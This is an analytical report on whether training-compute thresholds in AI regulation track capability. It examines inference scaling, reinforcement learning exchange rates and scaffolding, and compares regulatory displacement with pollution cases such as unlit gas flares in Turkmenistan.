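At first, reasoning training took little compute compared with pretraining. In Epoch AI's comparison, GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond and 50% on MATH Level 5, while o1 on its high setting scored 77% and 95%. Epoch AI guesses that o1's reasoning training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, and argues that using the same amount for more pretraining would have made almost no difference. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1-Zero went from 10% to 71% on AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems, with reinforcement learning that took about a fifth as much compute as its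 pretraining.

These numbers allow a rough exchange rate between the two kinds of FLOP. If G is the compute-equivalent gain and x is reinforcement learning's compute as a fraction of pretraining's, then matching the gain through pretraining would take G − 1 times the original pretraining compute, whereas reinforcement learning took x times it:

pretraining FLOP matched by one reinforcement learning FLOP = (G − 1) / x

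With G = 10 and x = 0.1, each FLOP of reinforcement learning raises scores as much as 90 FLOP of pretraining. But this figure attributes all of the gain from longer answers to reinforcement learning. The table shows the exchange rate when only part of the gain is attributed to training, assuming that scores rise by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Share of the gain credited to training | Gain from training alone | Exchange rate at x = 0.1 | Exchange rate at x = 1 |
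| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of it | 10 | 90 | 9 |
| Half (Ho and Berg) | 3.2 | 22 | 2.2 |
| 18% (Ord, MATH Level 5) | 1.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 8% (Ord, Mock AIME) | 1.2 | 2 | 0.2 |

When reinforcement learning is a small part of training, it adds more capability per FLOP than pretraining under all of these assumptions. That advantage can disappear if reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining but adds no more capability than it did at the smaller scale. The last column is deliberately pessimistic, since a developer who uses ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning presumably gains some capability from the increase.

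The share of training compute used after pretraining has probably risen a lot. When lawmakers drafted the EU's AI Act, pretraining took 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI. Epoch estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- or fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training would catch up with pretraining in four to seven months if it started at 10%. At least one company, xAI, seems to have reached that point. A commenter on a LessWrong thread by tdko says xAI acknowledged spending similar amounts on pretraining and reinforcement learning for its model Grok, though this is second-hand. Anthropic gave no breakdown in its December 2026 disclosure.

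Even a published share might omit the compute used to train and run reward models, which score the attempts during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI notes that regulators' compute counts usually leave this compute out. Including it would raise x and lower the exchange rate.

### Why a complete count can still mislead

Suppose two developers each train a model, and the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to both. The first uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining and 9 × 10^23 for reinforcement learning. The second uses the same total, 9.9 × 10^24, for pretraining alone. The count includes every operation in both cases, and both models fall just below the threshold.

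On the benchmarks where the tenfold estimate holds, the first model performs like one pretrained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP when it can reason at length. If users limit it to short answers and Ord's MATH split is right, it performs like one pretrained with about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Both figures are above the threshold. The second model performs in line with its actual pretraining compute of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

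Counting the compute used for reinforcement learning, as the EU and California do, doesn't solve this. It raises the first developer's total by a tenth, while the model may perform as well as one pretrained with ten times the compute. The error is in converting compute to capability, just as an outdated emission factor gives the wrong emissions even when the sources are counted correctly.

A regulator could in principle correct the factor by giving each FLOP of reinforcement learning a greater weight, but in the table above that weight ranges from below 1 to 90. It depends on the benchmark, on how much reinforcement learning the developer has already done, and on how long the model is allowed to reason after release, which the developer can't know when adding up the training compute.

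## Measuring how far running compute can replace training compute

Testers can measure how much a model gains from longer runs by giving it a range of token budgets and plotting the results.

### From one score to a capability curve

A token budget is the number of tokens an AI agent may read and write before the tester stops it. A capability curve shows how the agent's score rises with the budget. Testers don't need a separate run for each point on the curve, because they can set one large budget and record how many tokens the agent had used when it first solved the task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from AISI, calculate it this way for tasks with a right answer:

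score at budget t = runs that succeeded within t tokens / all runs

A hypothetical agent tries four tasks. It solves one after 200,000 tokens, another after 3 million and a third after 20 million, and it never solves the fourth. Its score is 25% at a budget of 1 million tokens, 50% at 10 million and 75% at 50 million. A tester who stopped at 1 million would report 25% and could not tell that a larger budget would raise the score.

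A curve calculated this way can never fall, because each run is scored by its best answer. Users usually get only one answer. When McFadyen and colleagues instead scored the first or last answer of each run, most results dropped. The drop was largest on a medical benchmark, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

An agent can use a larger budget for one long attempt or for many separate attempts in parallel. A job that takes 5 million tokens needs a long attempt, because ten attempts of 1 million tokens each will all fail. Parallel attempts help when each one has some chance of success. If that chance is 10%, ten independent attempts will produce at least one success about 65% of the time. But someone still has to recognise the right answer, since picking one of the ten at random succeeds only 10% of the time, the same as a single attempt.

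*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found two limits in ten leading models. Performance plateaued as attempts got longer, and when the models made several attempts in parallel, they had trouble choosing the right answer among them.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares the two approaches at budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, using Elo ratings, as in chess. A lead of 400 Elo points means winning ten times for every loss. Making ten times as many independent attempts and keeping the best gains the same 400 points, because the best result in the larger batch will beat the best in the smaller batch ten times out of eleven. All four agent systems kept improving as their budgets grew, but by the end each was gaining fewer than 400 points per tenfold increase. At that point, independent attempts would have been a better use of the tokens, provided that someone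 could identify the best result.

Scaffolding instead changes what the agent can do with each token. For example, an agent that can run its own code finds its mistakes sooner than one that can only reread the code.

### What longer runs added in the AISI study

McFadyen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with nearly the same simple scaffold throughout. Token budgets ranged from 5 to 30 million on five public benchmarks and were 50 million on a set of 71 hacking challenges and 100 million on a simulated attack on a computer network. When an agent's working memory filled up, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary so the agent could continue.

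The hacking results show the largest effect. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of the tasks were solved only with budgets above 10 million tokens. Raising the budget twentyfold, from 2.5 to 50 million tokens, extended the frontier time horizon about sevenfold, from roughly 2 hours to 14. The time horizon here is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes 80% of the time. It grew this much because the tasks that need the most tokens are mostly the longest ones, which have the most influence on the horizon.

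Both horizons are rough estimates because they come from a fitted curve. The network attack is a more direct check. It would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

Newer models also made better use of long runs. With a budget of 50 million tokens, the trend in time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper than with 2.5 million. A tester who uses a small budget may therefore also underestimate how fast models are improving.

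Results on the public benchmarks were more mixed. The table shows average gains in percentage points. The third column compares the largest budget testers typically use with the study's cap. The fourth compares a run's first answer with its best, and the last compares one long attempt with ten shorter ones that share the same total budget.

| Benchmark | Budgets compared, tokens | Longer runs | Repeated answers | Ten parallel attempts |
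| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

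The gains overlap, so they can't be added together. The FrontierMath figures are also uncertain because the study used only 12 of the benchmark's problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is between one and two problems.

HealthBench gained almost nothing from longer runs, even with more than 600 times the usual budget. Models did benefit from answering again, but they got 90% of that benefit by their third answer. The 28-point gain from parallel attempts credits the model with the best of ten answers as judged by a grader that has a doctor-written marking scheme. A patient would have to choose among the ten without one. (The last two columns for HealthBench count answers that scored above a cut-off, so they aren't on the same scale as the 0.3.)

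Feedback made a similar difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Letting the model answer repeatedly raised its score by 25 points when the testers told it whether each answer was right, and by 9 when they didn't. Few people with a question that hard can ask someone who already knows the answer. An attacker, however, can see whether an attack worked, so a high-budget hacking score is more realistic than an exam score that depends on an answer key.

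The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because testers already use millions of tokens on them. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised software scores by about 25%.

Another possible reason that scores on SWE-Bench Pro flattened is that many of its tasks were broken. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, reviewed all 731 public tasks and repaired or removed 480. In many, the hidden tests checked for something the instructions never mentioned, so a correct solution could fail. The paper cites an OpenAI estimate that about 30% of the tasks were broken. In AISI's study, models solved 67% with one long attempt and 70% with ten shorter ones, about what one would expect if nearly a third of the tasks were impossible. On the repaired version, the best agent solves 99.4%. That agent is also newer, so the repairs can't explain the whole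 increase, but a flat curve isn't enough to show that a model has reached its limit.

### How much scaffolding adds

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) is the best recent attempt to isolate the effect of scaffolding. GAIA is a set of general-assistant tasks that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Starace published predictions and methods in advance, then ran five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions, three times each. The simplest scaffold, ReAct, has the model alternate between thinking and acting. Another has it write a full plan before it starts, and the third divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that checks progress.

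Changing the scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score on the harder questions by 28 percentage points, and GPT-5.5's by only about 6. The results did not support Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold.

The 28-point figure leaves out runs affected by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures halves it to 14. Opus's large gap is between ReAct and the other two scaffolds, which shared a different web tool, so better searching could explain some of the apparent benefit of planning. Structure alone does seem to matter sometimes, since the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 got clearly different scores on the easier questions under the two scaffolds with identical tools. Starace ran every model with its built-in reasoning switched off, which may have made a separate planning step more useful than usual.

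Evidence conflicts on whether commercial scaffolds improve coding agents' performance. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. But METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither Claude Code nor Codex beat METR's own general-purpose scaffolds on time horizon, at least for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

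I think the most likely explanation is that a model performs much worse with a poor scaffold, but little better with an elaborate scaffold than with a simple one that works well.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports SWE-bench scores that fit this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the scaffold. With Opus 4.5, a scaffold of about 100 lines of code scored 76.8%, and a far larger system scored 77.6%. Dan and colleagues similarly found that, for models with published weights, changing the scaffold affected the cost of a run more than its accuracy.

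Davidson and colleagues introduced the idea of expressing such gains as training compute in 2023, in a survey of tools, prompts, scaffolds and methods of choosing among answers. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* summarises the results. The typical gain on relevant benchmarks was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 5 to 30. Adapting the model took less than 10% of the pretraining compute, and often less than 0.1%. Most of the methods didn't increase the compute needed to run the model, though a few increased it up to about a hundredfold.

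Those models are long out of date, but later work on a small model gives a similar figure. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) let Llama 3.1 8B look up relevant passages and combine several answers on a test of general knowledge. Together these methods were worth at least 11 times the training compute. Looking up passages with a search tool, which can supply facts that the model never learned, accounted for a factor of about 3.6 by itself.

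### Ord's two arguments

Ord drew out what this means for compute thresholds in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). The first argument is that people can strengthen a finished model by running it for longer. Ord offers a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of inference

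A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual compute would gain 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude in effective training compute. It would perform like a model trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. That is above both the EU and California thresholds, but the model's official training compute would still be 10^24 FLOP.

Ord acknowledges that many methods stop helping long before a 10,000-fold increase in running compute, but argues that companies are quickly finding ways past these plateaus. OpenAI showed its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. A user could also keep the total bill manageable by reserving the extra compute for a few important tasks.

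The second argument is that running compute can produce training data for a better model. A developer runs a model for a long time to get unusually good answers, then trains a new model to give answers of that quality quickly. The new model can then run for a long time to produce still better answers, which the developer uses to train the next model.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. Its network suggested moves, a search program used the network thousands of times to look ahead, and training then taught the network to predict what the search would choose. After 72 hours of training, it beat an earlier champion program 100 games to none. After 40 days, it had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. Most of the best human players were rated in the low 3,000s, so after repeated training the network alone played at roughly professional strength, and search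 still added more than 2,000 points.

Go has clear rules for who wins, which makes it easy to tell good training data from bad. Mathematics and programming offer similar checks, but many other tasks don't. Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), published eight months after the first essay, notes that nobody had yet seen a company make the full cycle work for language models.

The two arguments point to different problems for a threshold. No current count includes the compute used to run models for users, but the EU does count compute that generates training data. Ord mainly worries about timing in the second case, because the EU's duties apply when a company puts a model on the market, and the company could repeat the cycle several times before then. The later report also softens the first argument. It says longer runs "complicate" compute thresholds, while the essay said they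 threatened to break them. Heavily trained models can run for longer too, so the most capable systems will probably still be those with a lot of training compute.

### Testing the exchange rate

Ruiloba Portilla (2026) replied to both arguments in August with *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. The paper was part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose governance team has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. If running models for longer could easily replace training, that ban would achieve much less.

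Ruiloba Portilla combined public benchmark results with estimates of each model's training compute and found that scores rose more slowly as models used more tokens, and eventually stopped rising. Models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. A model trained with a tenth of the compute needed about 25 times as many tokens (1.4 orders of magnitude) at inference to reach the same score.

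The last figure, 1.4 orders of magnitude, doesn't match the example behind it. To score 70% on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and those trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. That is about 14 times as many, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. A gap of 1.4 orders would have required about 2.8 million tokens, so rounding can't explain the difference. Someone may have mistaken a factor of 14 for 1.4 orders.

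The corrected figure still falls within the range that Ruiloba Portilla compares it with. In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated that cutting training compute by one order of magnitude requires increasing inference compute by one to two. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their figures for individual methods. The table gives these in orders of magnitude, and its last column divides the inference figure by the training figure.

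| Method | Largest change in training | Matching change in inference | Inference orders per training order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changing the balance of model size and data | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Removing unneeded parameters | about 1 | about 1 | 1 |
| Tree search, as in AlphaGo Zero | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Many attempts, expensive to check | 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Many attempts, cheap to check | 3 | 6 | 2 |

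Ord's 0.7 implies a rate of 1 / 0.7, or 1.43, which is close to the uncorrected 1.4. Ord relied partly on the same 2023 work, so the agreement isn't independent support.

The error matters more when replacing more training compute. Replacing three orders of magnitude of training would take about 3,000 times as many tokens at a rate of 1.16, and about 16,000 times as many at 1.4, but there is little reason to expect either rate to hold that far. The only method in the table that can replace three orders is making repeated attempts whose results are easy to check, and it needs a millionfold increase in inference rather than Ord's 10,000-fold. Combining methods might reduce that increase.

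The 14-fold figure has other weaknesses. Ruiloba Portilla grouped models into bands of training compute, each about a factor of three wide, so two models from bands a factor of ten apart could differ in training compute by a factor of anywhere from 3 to 30. The training compute figures for most closed models are also estimates by outsiders.

A smaller model also uses less compute for each token, so token counts may considerably overstate the extra compute needed to replace training with longer runs. If a developer divides a tenfold increase in training compute evenly between model size and data, the larger model has about 3.2 times as many parameters. The smaller model then uses 14 times as many tokens but only about 4.5 times as much compute to run.

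The evidence for a plateau is also weaker than it looks. Most of the lines in Ruiloba Portilla's graphs connect different models that used different numbers of tokens, so they don't show how any one model's capability changes with more tokens. If weak models tend to produce longer outputs, scores will fall at high token counts even if longer runs help each model. The benchmarks were mostly exam-style questions, and the analysis didn't cover repeated attempts, the method with the longest reach in the table. In AISI's hacking tests, the scores of all ten models were still rising at 50 million tokens.

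The claim that better-trained models lead at every budget has firmer support. OpenAI released two open models on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and used about nine times as much compute to train the larger one. The larger model scored higher at every reasoning setting. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each increase in tokens. On a test of agents doing customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more from extra tokens. Ruiloba Portilla concludes from such results that longer runs replace training most effectively on hard tasks, but the results suggest the opposite, because a small model that gains little from extra tokens on hard tasks can't use them to catch up.

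### Where each kind of compute needs the other

Running compute replaces training compute best when a model already has some chance of success and can check its work with little compute. A model that finds one in a hundred software bugs per attempt will find many more in a thousand attempts, and a test program can confirm which are real.

Extra running compute helps much less when the model lacks a workable approach. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) asked AI agents to improve other models. On an easy set of mathematics problems, the agents made about 90% of their progress in the first half of their token budget, and the remaining 11 million tokens added only 2.1 points. On harder problems, they kept refining their initial strategy even when the task called for a different one. More training may be the only way past such a limit. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference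 cost burden* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks that were previously impossible with any amount of running compute. Many of those tasks also take long runs, so they require both more training and more running compute.

Developers can plan for both training and running compute from the start. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) found that a developer who expects to make many attempts per question should train a smaller model on more data than the standard scaling laws recommend. The training FLOP stay the same, but each attempt uses less compute, so the model can make more of them. The experiments were tiny by current standards, at around 10^19 FLOP, but companies seem to be moving in that direction. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models have been shrinking by half about every 15 months relative to the size the scaling laws recommend.

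### Who can afford the substitution

Longer runs add to the cost of every answer, so whether they are cheaper than more training depends on how many answers someone needs.

Suppose one model has 100 billion parameters and was trained with 10^24 FLOP, and another has 300 billion and was trained with 10^25 FLOP. The larger model answers a question in 1,000 tokens, which takes 6 × 10^14 FLOP at two operations per parameter per token. If the smaller model needs 14.4 times as many tokens, each of its answers takes about 2.9 × 10^15 FLOP. The smaller model takes 9 × 10^24 fewer FLOP to train but 2.3 × 10^15 more per answer, so it uses less compute overall up to about 4 billion answers. At the uncorrected rate of 1.4 orders of magnitude, the break-even point would be about 2 billion answers.

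A company with a billion users could pass 4 billion answers within days, so it has good reason to train the larger model. Epoch AI's allocation formula supports the same conclusion. At an exchange rate of 1.16, a company that wants to minimise its total compute should use about 54% of it for training. If the company undertrained a popular model to stay below a regulatory threshold, it would need more compute overall.

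Someone with a thousand important problems is in the opposite position, because even if each one took a thousand times as many tokens as in the example, the extra running compute would be about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, a tiny fraction of the training compute saved by using the smaller model. A person who downloads an open model doesn't have to pay for training. Substituting running compute for training compute is therefore most useful for a few difficult tasks, and someone planning a serious attack might use a model in this way.

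Smaller AI companies are less able to replace training compute with running compute at scale. Ord points out that if every task takes 100 times as much compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in a year as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A company that lacks the chips to train a frontier model usually also lacks the chips to serve millions of users with long runs.

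The cost barrier is falling, although estimates of the speed vary widely. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score typically falls 73-fold a year, though other ways of averaging give figures from 27-fold to 32,000-fold. Epoch AI estimates 5- to 10-fold a year and warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small models trained to imitate large ones. The lower estimate is probably safer for planning. Even at that rate, a run that costs 14 times too much today would become affordable in about 14 to 20 months.

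## Telling activity that was never counted from activity that moved

A developer who trains a smaller model and runs it for longer uses compute that no threshold counts. The developer may have chosen this because of the threshold, or because longer runs were the better way to get good answers. The amount of uncounted compute is the same either way, so it can't show which reason applies. Investigators have to look at when the activity changed, who changed it and what else they stood to gain.

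### Signs that a rule moved the activity

Four signs suggest that activity moved in response to a rule: it shifts after the rule appears, it shifts most among the people the rule affects most, results cluster just on the permitted side of the threshold, and nobody can find another good reason for the change.

Nvidia's response to export controls is a fairly clear case of activity that moved. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of powerful chips that exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, which was the speed of Nvidia's A100. Reuters reported the next month that Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a nearly identical chip with a speed of 400. Without the restriction, no customer would want the slower link. But 400 is well below 600, so a search limited to chips just under the threshold could have missed the A800.

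Any one sign can mislead, because companies may act on a draft before it becomes law, and lawmakers may set a threshold where there was already a gap.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 why effort shifts in this way. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, they model an employer who can measure only some of a worker's tasks well. In one of their examples, teachers whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may neglect teaching creative thinking, which the tests don't cover.

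In a simple version with two tasks, the worker chooses efforts t₁ and t₂ to maximise:

a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ − (½t₁² + ½t₂² + k t₁t₂)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the rewards for each unit of effort, and the part in brackets is what the effort costs the worker. The number k, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the tasks compete. (The full model also includes measurement error and the worker's dislike of risk.) As long as both tasks get some effort, the best choice for the second is:

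t₂ = (a₂ − k a₁) / (1 − k²)

If both rewards are 1 and k is 0.5, the worker puts 0.67 units of effort into each task. If the employer raises the first reward to 1.5, effort on the first task doubles to 1.33 and effort on the second halves to 0.33, although the reward for the second hasn't changed. If k is 0, raising the first reward doesn't change effort on the second task. Displacement therefore happens only if counted and uncounted activities compete for something, such as hours, money or gas. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that an employer may do better to pay a flat wage than to reward only the measurable task.

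Air and water pollution offer a good test because the Clean Air Act sets tighter limits for plants in counties whose air fails a federal standard. Matthew Gibson's *Regulation-Induced Pollution Substitution* (2019) studied the effect of those limits using the toxic releases that plants report to the EPA. Regulated plants increased their ratio of water to air emissions by 177% and roughly doubled their releases into water. Regulating an average plant also raised air emissions by 11% at unregulated plants owned by the same company.

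The shift was strongest where the rule applied, so a general change in industry doesn't easily explain it. But a large percentage increase can be only a few tonnes if a plant used to discharge little. Michael Greenstone's 2003 study of iron and steel plants found little evidence of such a shift, so the effect probably depends on how easily an industry can swap one kind of pollution for another.

### Unlit flares on Turkmenistan's west coast

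If a flare's flame goes out and the gas keeps flowing, the flare becomes a vent. The site then looks cleaner from far away because the flame was the visible part.

Irakulis-Loitxate, Guanter and colleagues (2022), in *Satellites Detect Abatable Super-Emissions*, looked for this on the desert coast of western Turkmenistan. They surveyed about 21,500 square kilometres from January 2017 to November 2020. They used TROPOMI to decide where to search, and 13 sharper images to locate sources and measure 25 plumes, at rates from 1,400 to 19,600 kg an hour. They then built a history of each source from Sentinel-2, which passes over at least every five days. Flames show up in the Sentinel-2 images as a strong infrared signal, so the researchers could compare when a site burned gas with when it vented it.

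Researchers found 29 large emitters, of which 24 were unlit flares and two were leaking pipelines. They couldn't identify the other three, but all three sat directly above pipes.

The time series suggests that venting rose because flaring fell. The volume of gas flared in these fields was more than 90% lower in 2020 than in 2012. The number of plumes detected rose from 161 in 2018 to 339 in 2020, and the increase remained after correction for cloudy days. Three of the flares were burning when the study began, then went out and later released methane. At least six others had burned at some point before they vented.

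Those observed switches are the best evidence for displacement, but they cover only nine of the 24 flares. At one of the nine, the flame disappeared in July 2018 and the study didn't detect methane until July 2019. A simple switch from burning to venting wouldn't leave a year's gap. The operator may have sold the gas in the meantime or vented it at rates below the study's detection limit of about 1,800 kg an hour.

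The yearly totals also don't fit neatly with the idea that operators switched from flaring to venting. Flaring in these fields had been falling since 2016, but plume detections also fell at first, from 250 in 2017 to 161 in 2018. At least 15 of the 29 emitters were already releasing large amounts of methane before 2017, and older satellite images show similar releases in these fields as far back as 1987. A vent that has operated for decades was more likely left out of the inventory than started in response to recent pressure on flaring.

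Turkmen law bans both continuous venting and continuous flaring, though it allows large releases for short periods, such as in emergencies. Five of the emitters were active on more than 38% of the clear days, which is hard to reconcile with that exception. Operators gain nothing legally by switching from flaring to venting, but they could have had a strong motive to let a flare go out, because inspectors and satellites could easily spot a flame, while almost nobody could detect methane from a single site until recently. Testing this explanation would require knowing when enforcement of the flaring ban tightened, and the study doesn't identify a date.

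Comparing operators gives little support to the idea that venting replaced flaring. Irakulis-Loitxate and colleagues found emissions only from fields managed by two state companies. They detected none from the fields of five foreign companies in the same area. If the ban on flaring had caused the venting, one might expect those companies to vent too, unless they had a buyer for the gas. Old equipment and poor maintenance could explain the difference, since a broken igniter leaves a flare unlit even when the operator wants it burning.

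One site did seem to respond to attention. Its emissions stopped in May 2019, right after another research team submitted a paper about it, and resumed within a few months. Perhaps the operator shut the gas off temporarily because of the attention, but a repair that later failed would look the same in satellite data.

Displacement is therefore plausible at the nine flares that changed from burning to venting, and much less certain at the rest. In either case, the researchers' warning against penalising flaring without also controlling venting holds, because the penalty would give operators a reason to vent gas instead of burning it, as some may already be doing.

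### Where the gas goes when a flare disappears

The total amount of gas limits the possible explanations:

gas produced = gas used + gas flared + gas vented

Suppose a field produces 100 units of gas, uses or sells 60 and flares 35. The remaining 5 must be escaping. If flaring falls to 15 while production and use stay the same, venting must have risen to 25.

Flares also release some methane. If all the gas is methane and the flares burn 98% of it, the field releases 0.02 × 35 + 5 = 5.7 units at first and 0.02 × 15 + 25 = 25.3 units afterwards. Visible flaring falls by 57%, while methane emissions more than quadruple.

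The same 57% fall could have a harmless cause. The table compares three explanations, assuming that enclosed burners also burn 98% of the gas.

| What happened | Used or sold | Visible flares | Enclosed burners | Vented | Methane released |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the change | 60 | 35 | 0 | 5 | 5.7 |
| The operator sold more gas | 80 | 15 | 0 | 5 | 5.3 |
| The operator enclosed some flares | 60 | 15 | 20 | 5 | 5.7 |
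| The operator vented more gas | 60 | 15 | 0 | 25 | 25.3 |

A satellite that detects only flames can't distinguish the last three rows. Sales records would identify the second, and a methane measurement would identify the fourth.

The balance works best for large changes. If the meters for used gas are off by 5%, or 3 units, the first estimate of venting could be anywhere from 2 to 8 units. A rise from 5 units to 25 would still stand out, but a rise to 7 could be meter error.

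A gas balance for western Turkmenistan would require reliable figures for how much gas each field produced and sold. Production data alone provide a partial check. Combined output from the fields with emissions fell by 23% between 2018 and 2019, so operators probably had less gas to dispose of. Yet plume detections rose from 161 to 194. Falling output could help explain the decline in flaring but not the extra plumes.

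An enclosed burner has its flame inside a metal chamber, which hides most of the light and heat that satellites use to detect flares. The Guardian reported in May 2024 that oil and gas companies in the United States, Britain, Germany and Norway appeared to have installed such equipment. Because the World Bank and others use satellites to track flaring, a company that encloses its flares could seem to have cut its flaring while burning as much gas as before.

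Companies have other reasons to enclose a flame. An enclosure spares neighbours the glare and some of the noise, and it shields the flame from wind, which can leave gas unburned. Technicians can also test the exhaust from a chamber more easily than the smoke from an open flare. Colorado requires many of the burners that control air pollution at oil and gas sites to be enclosed, so a company there may be enclosing its flame to comply with that rule. A former Texas regulator told the Guardian that enclosed burners were probably less efficient than ordinary flares. If so, the third row of the table is slightly too favourable.

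To show that companies were enclosing flares to hide them, a researcher would have to find more enclosures among operators with a satellite-monitored flaring target than among similar operators without one. Even if companies were hiding flares, most of the gas would still have burned, so the flaring count would fall by much more than methane emissions would rise.

### Did thresholds cause the turn to reasoning models?

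President Biden's executive order set its compute threshold in October 2023, the EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and OpenAI released its first reasoning models a month later. This sequence is consistent with activity having moved in response to the thresholds. But OpenAI had published research on rewarding a model for each correct step of its reasoning in May 2023, before either threshold existed.

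Later events fit displacement less well. President Trump revoked the US order in January 2025, but companies continued to expand reinforcement learning that year. California's threshold took effect in January 2026. In February, according to Cotra and Denain's trend lines, OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling at 0.156 a year instead of 0.022. A company that was neglecting pretraining to stay below the threshold should have shown a slower decline. Loss isn't a direct measure of compute, though, since better data and methods can lower it without any extra FLOP.

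Shifting compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning also does little to help a developer avoid these laws. Both the EU and California count reinforcement learning, so moving a FLOP there leaves the total unchanged. The developer gains only if the FLOP adds more capability there, which would be a good reason to move it even without the laws. A developer trying to avoid a threshold would do better to rely on compute used to run the model, which neither law counts.

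The shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning also happened where the thresholds exerted little pressure. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3 with 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. It could have tripled its pretraining and stayed under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but it developed R1 with reinforcement learning instead. Export controls on chips may have made a bigger pretraining run difficult, which would have given DeepSeek a reason to shift that American companies mostly lacked.

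OpenAI seems to have shifted toward post-training mainly for technical reasons. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base, and that post-training drove 18 months of gains while OpenAI had problems with pretraining. Anthropic, xAI and Google faced the same thresholds but were still gaining from larger pretraining runs, so the thresholds can't easily explain why OpenAI took a different path.

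OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with another tenfold increase in pretraining and then quietly retired it, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. OpenAI would hardly have trained that model if it had been holding back because of the thresholds.

Other companies also had doubts about ever-larger training runs. In late 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* cited press reports that three leading labs were disappointed with recent large runs. Smaller models were improving quickly, and Anthropic said its mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat its previous top model on several benchmarks. Reasoning models then gave companies another way to improve performance. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

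Bunching would be more direct evidence of avoidance. A researcher could sort models into bands of training compute, each covering a factor of two, and check for more models than expected just below a threshold and fewer just above it. Suppose the overall trend predicts ten models between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP and eight between 10^25 and 2 × 10^25. Counts of fifteen and three would be suspicious, but eleven and seven could easily be due to chance.

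No published study appears to have tested for bunching at either the 10^25 or the 10^26 threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. A bunching test could use such a forecast for its expected counts, but the forecast doesn't show whether models are missing just above a threshold.

The available compute figures may also be too rough to reveal a real cluster below the threshold. Nesov's guess for the Claude Opus 4 series fell about fourfold after Anthropic's disclosure, enough to move a model by two of the bands in the example. Only the developers' own figures would be precise enough, and most developers keep them secret.

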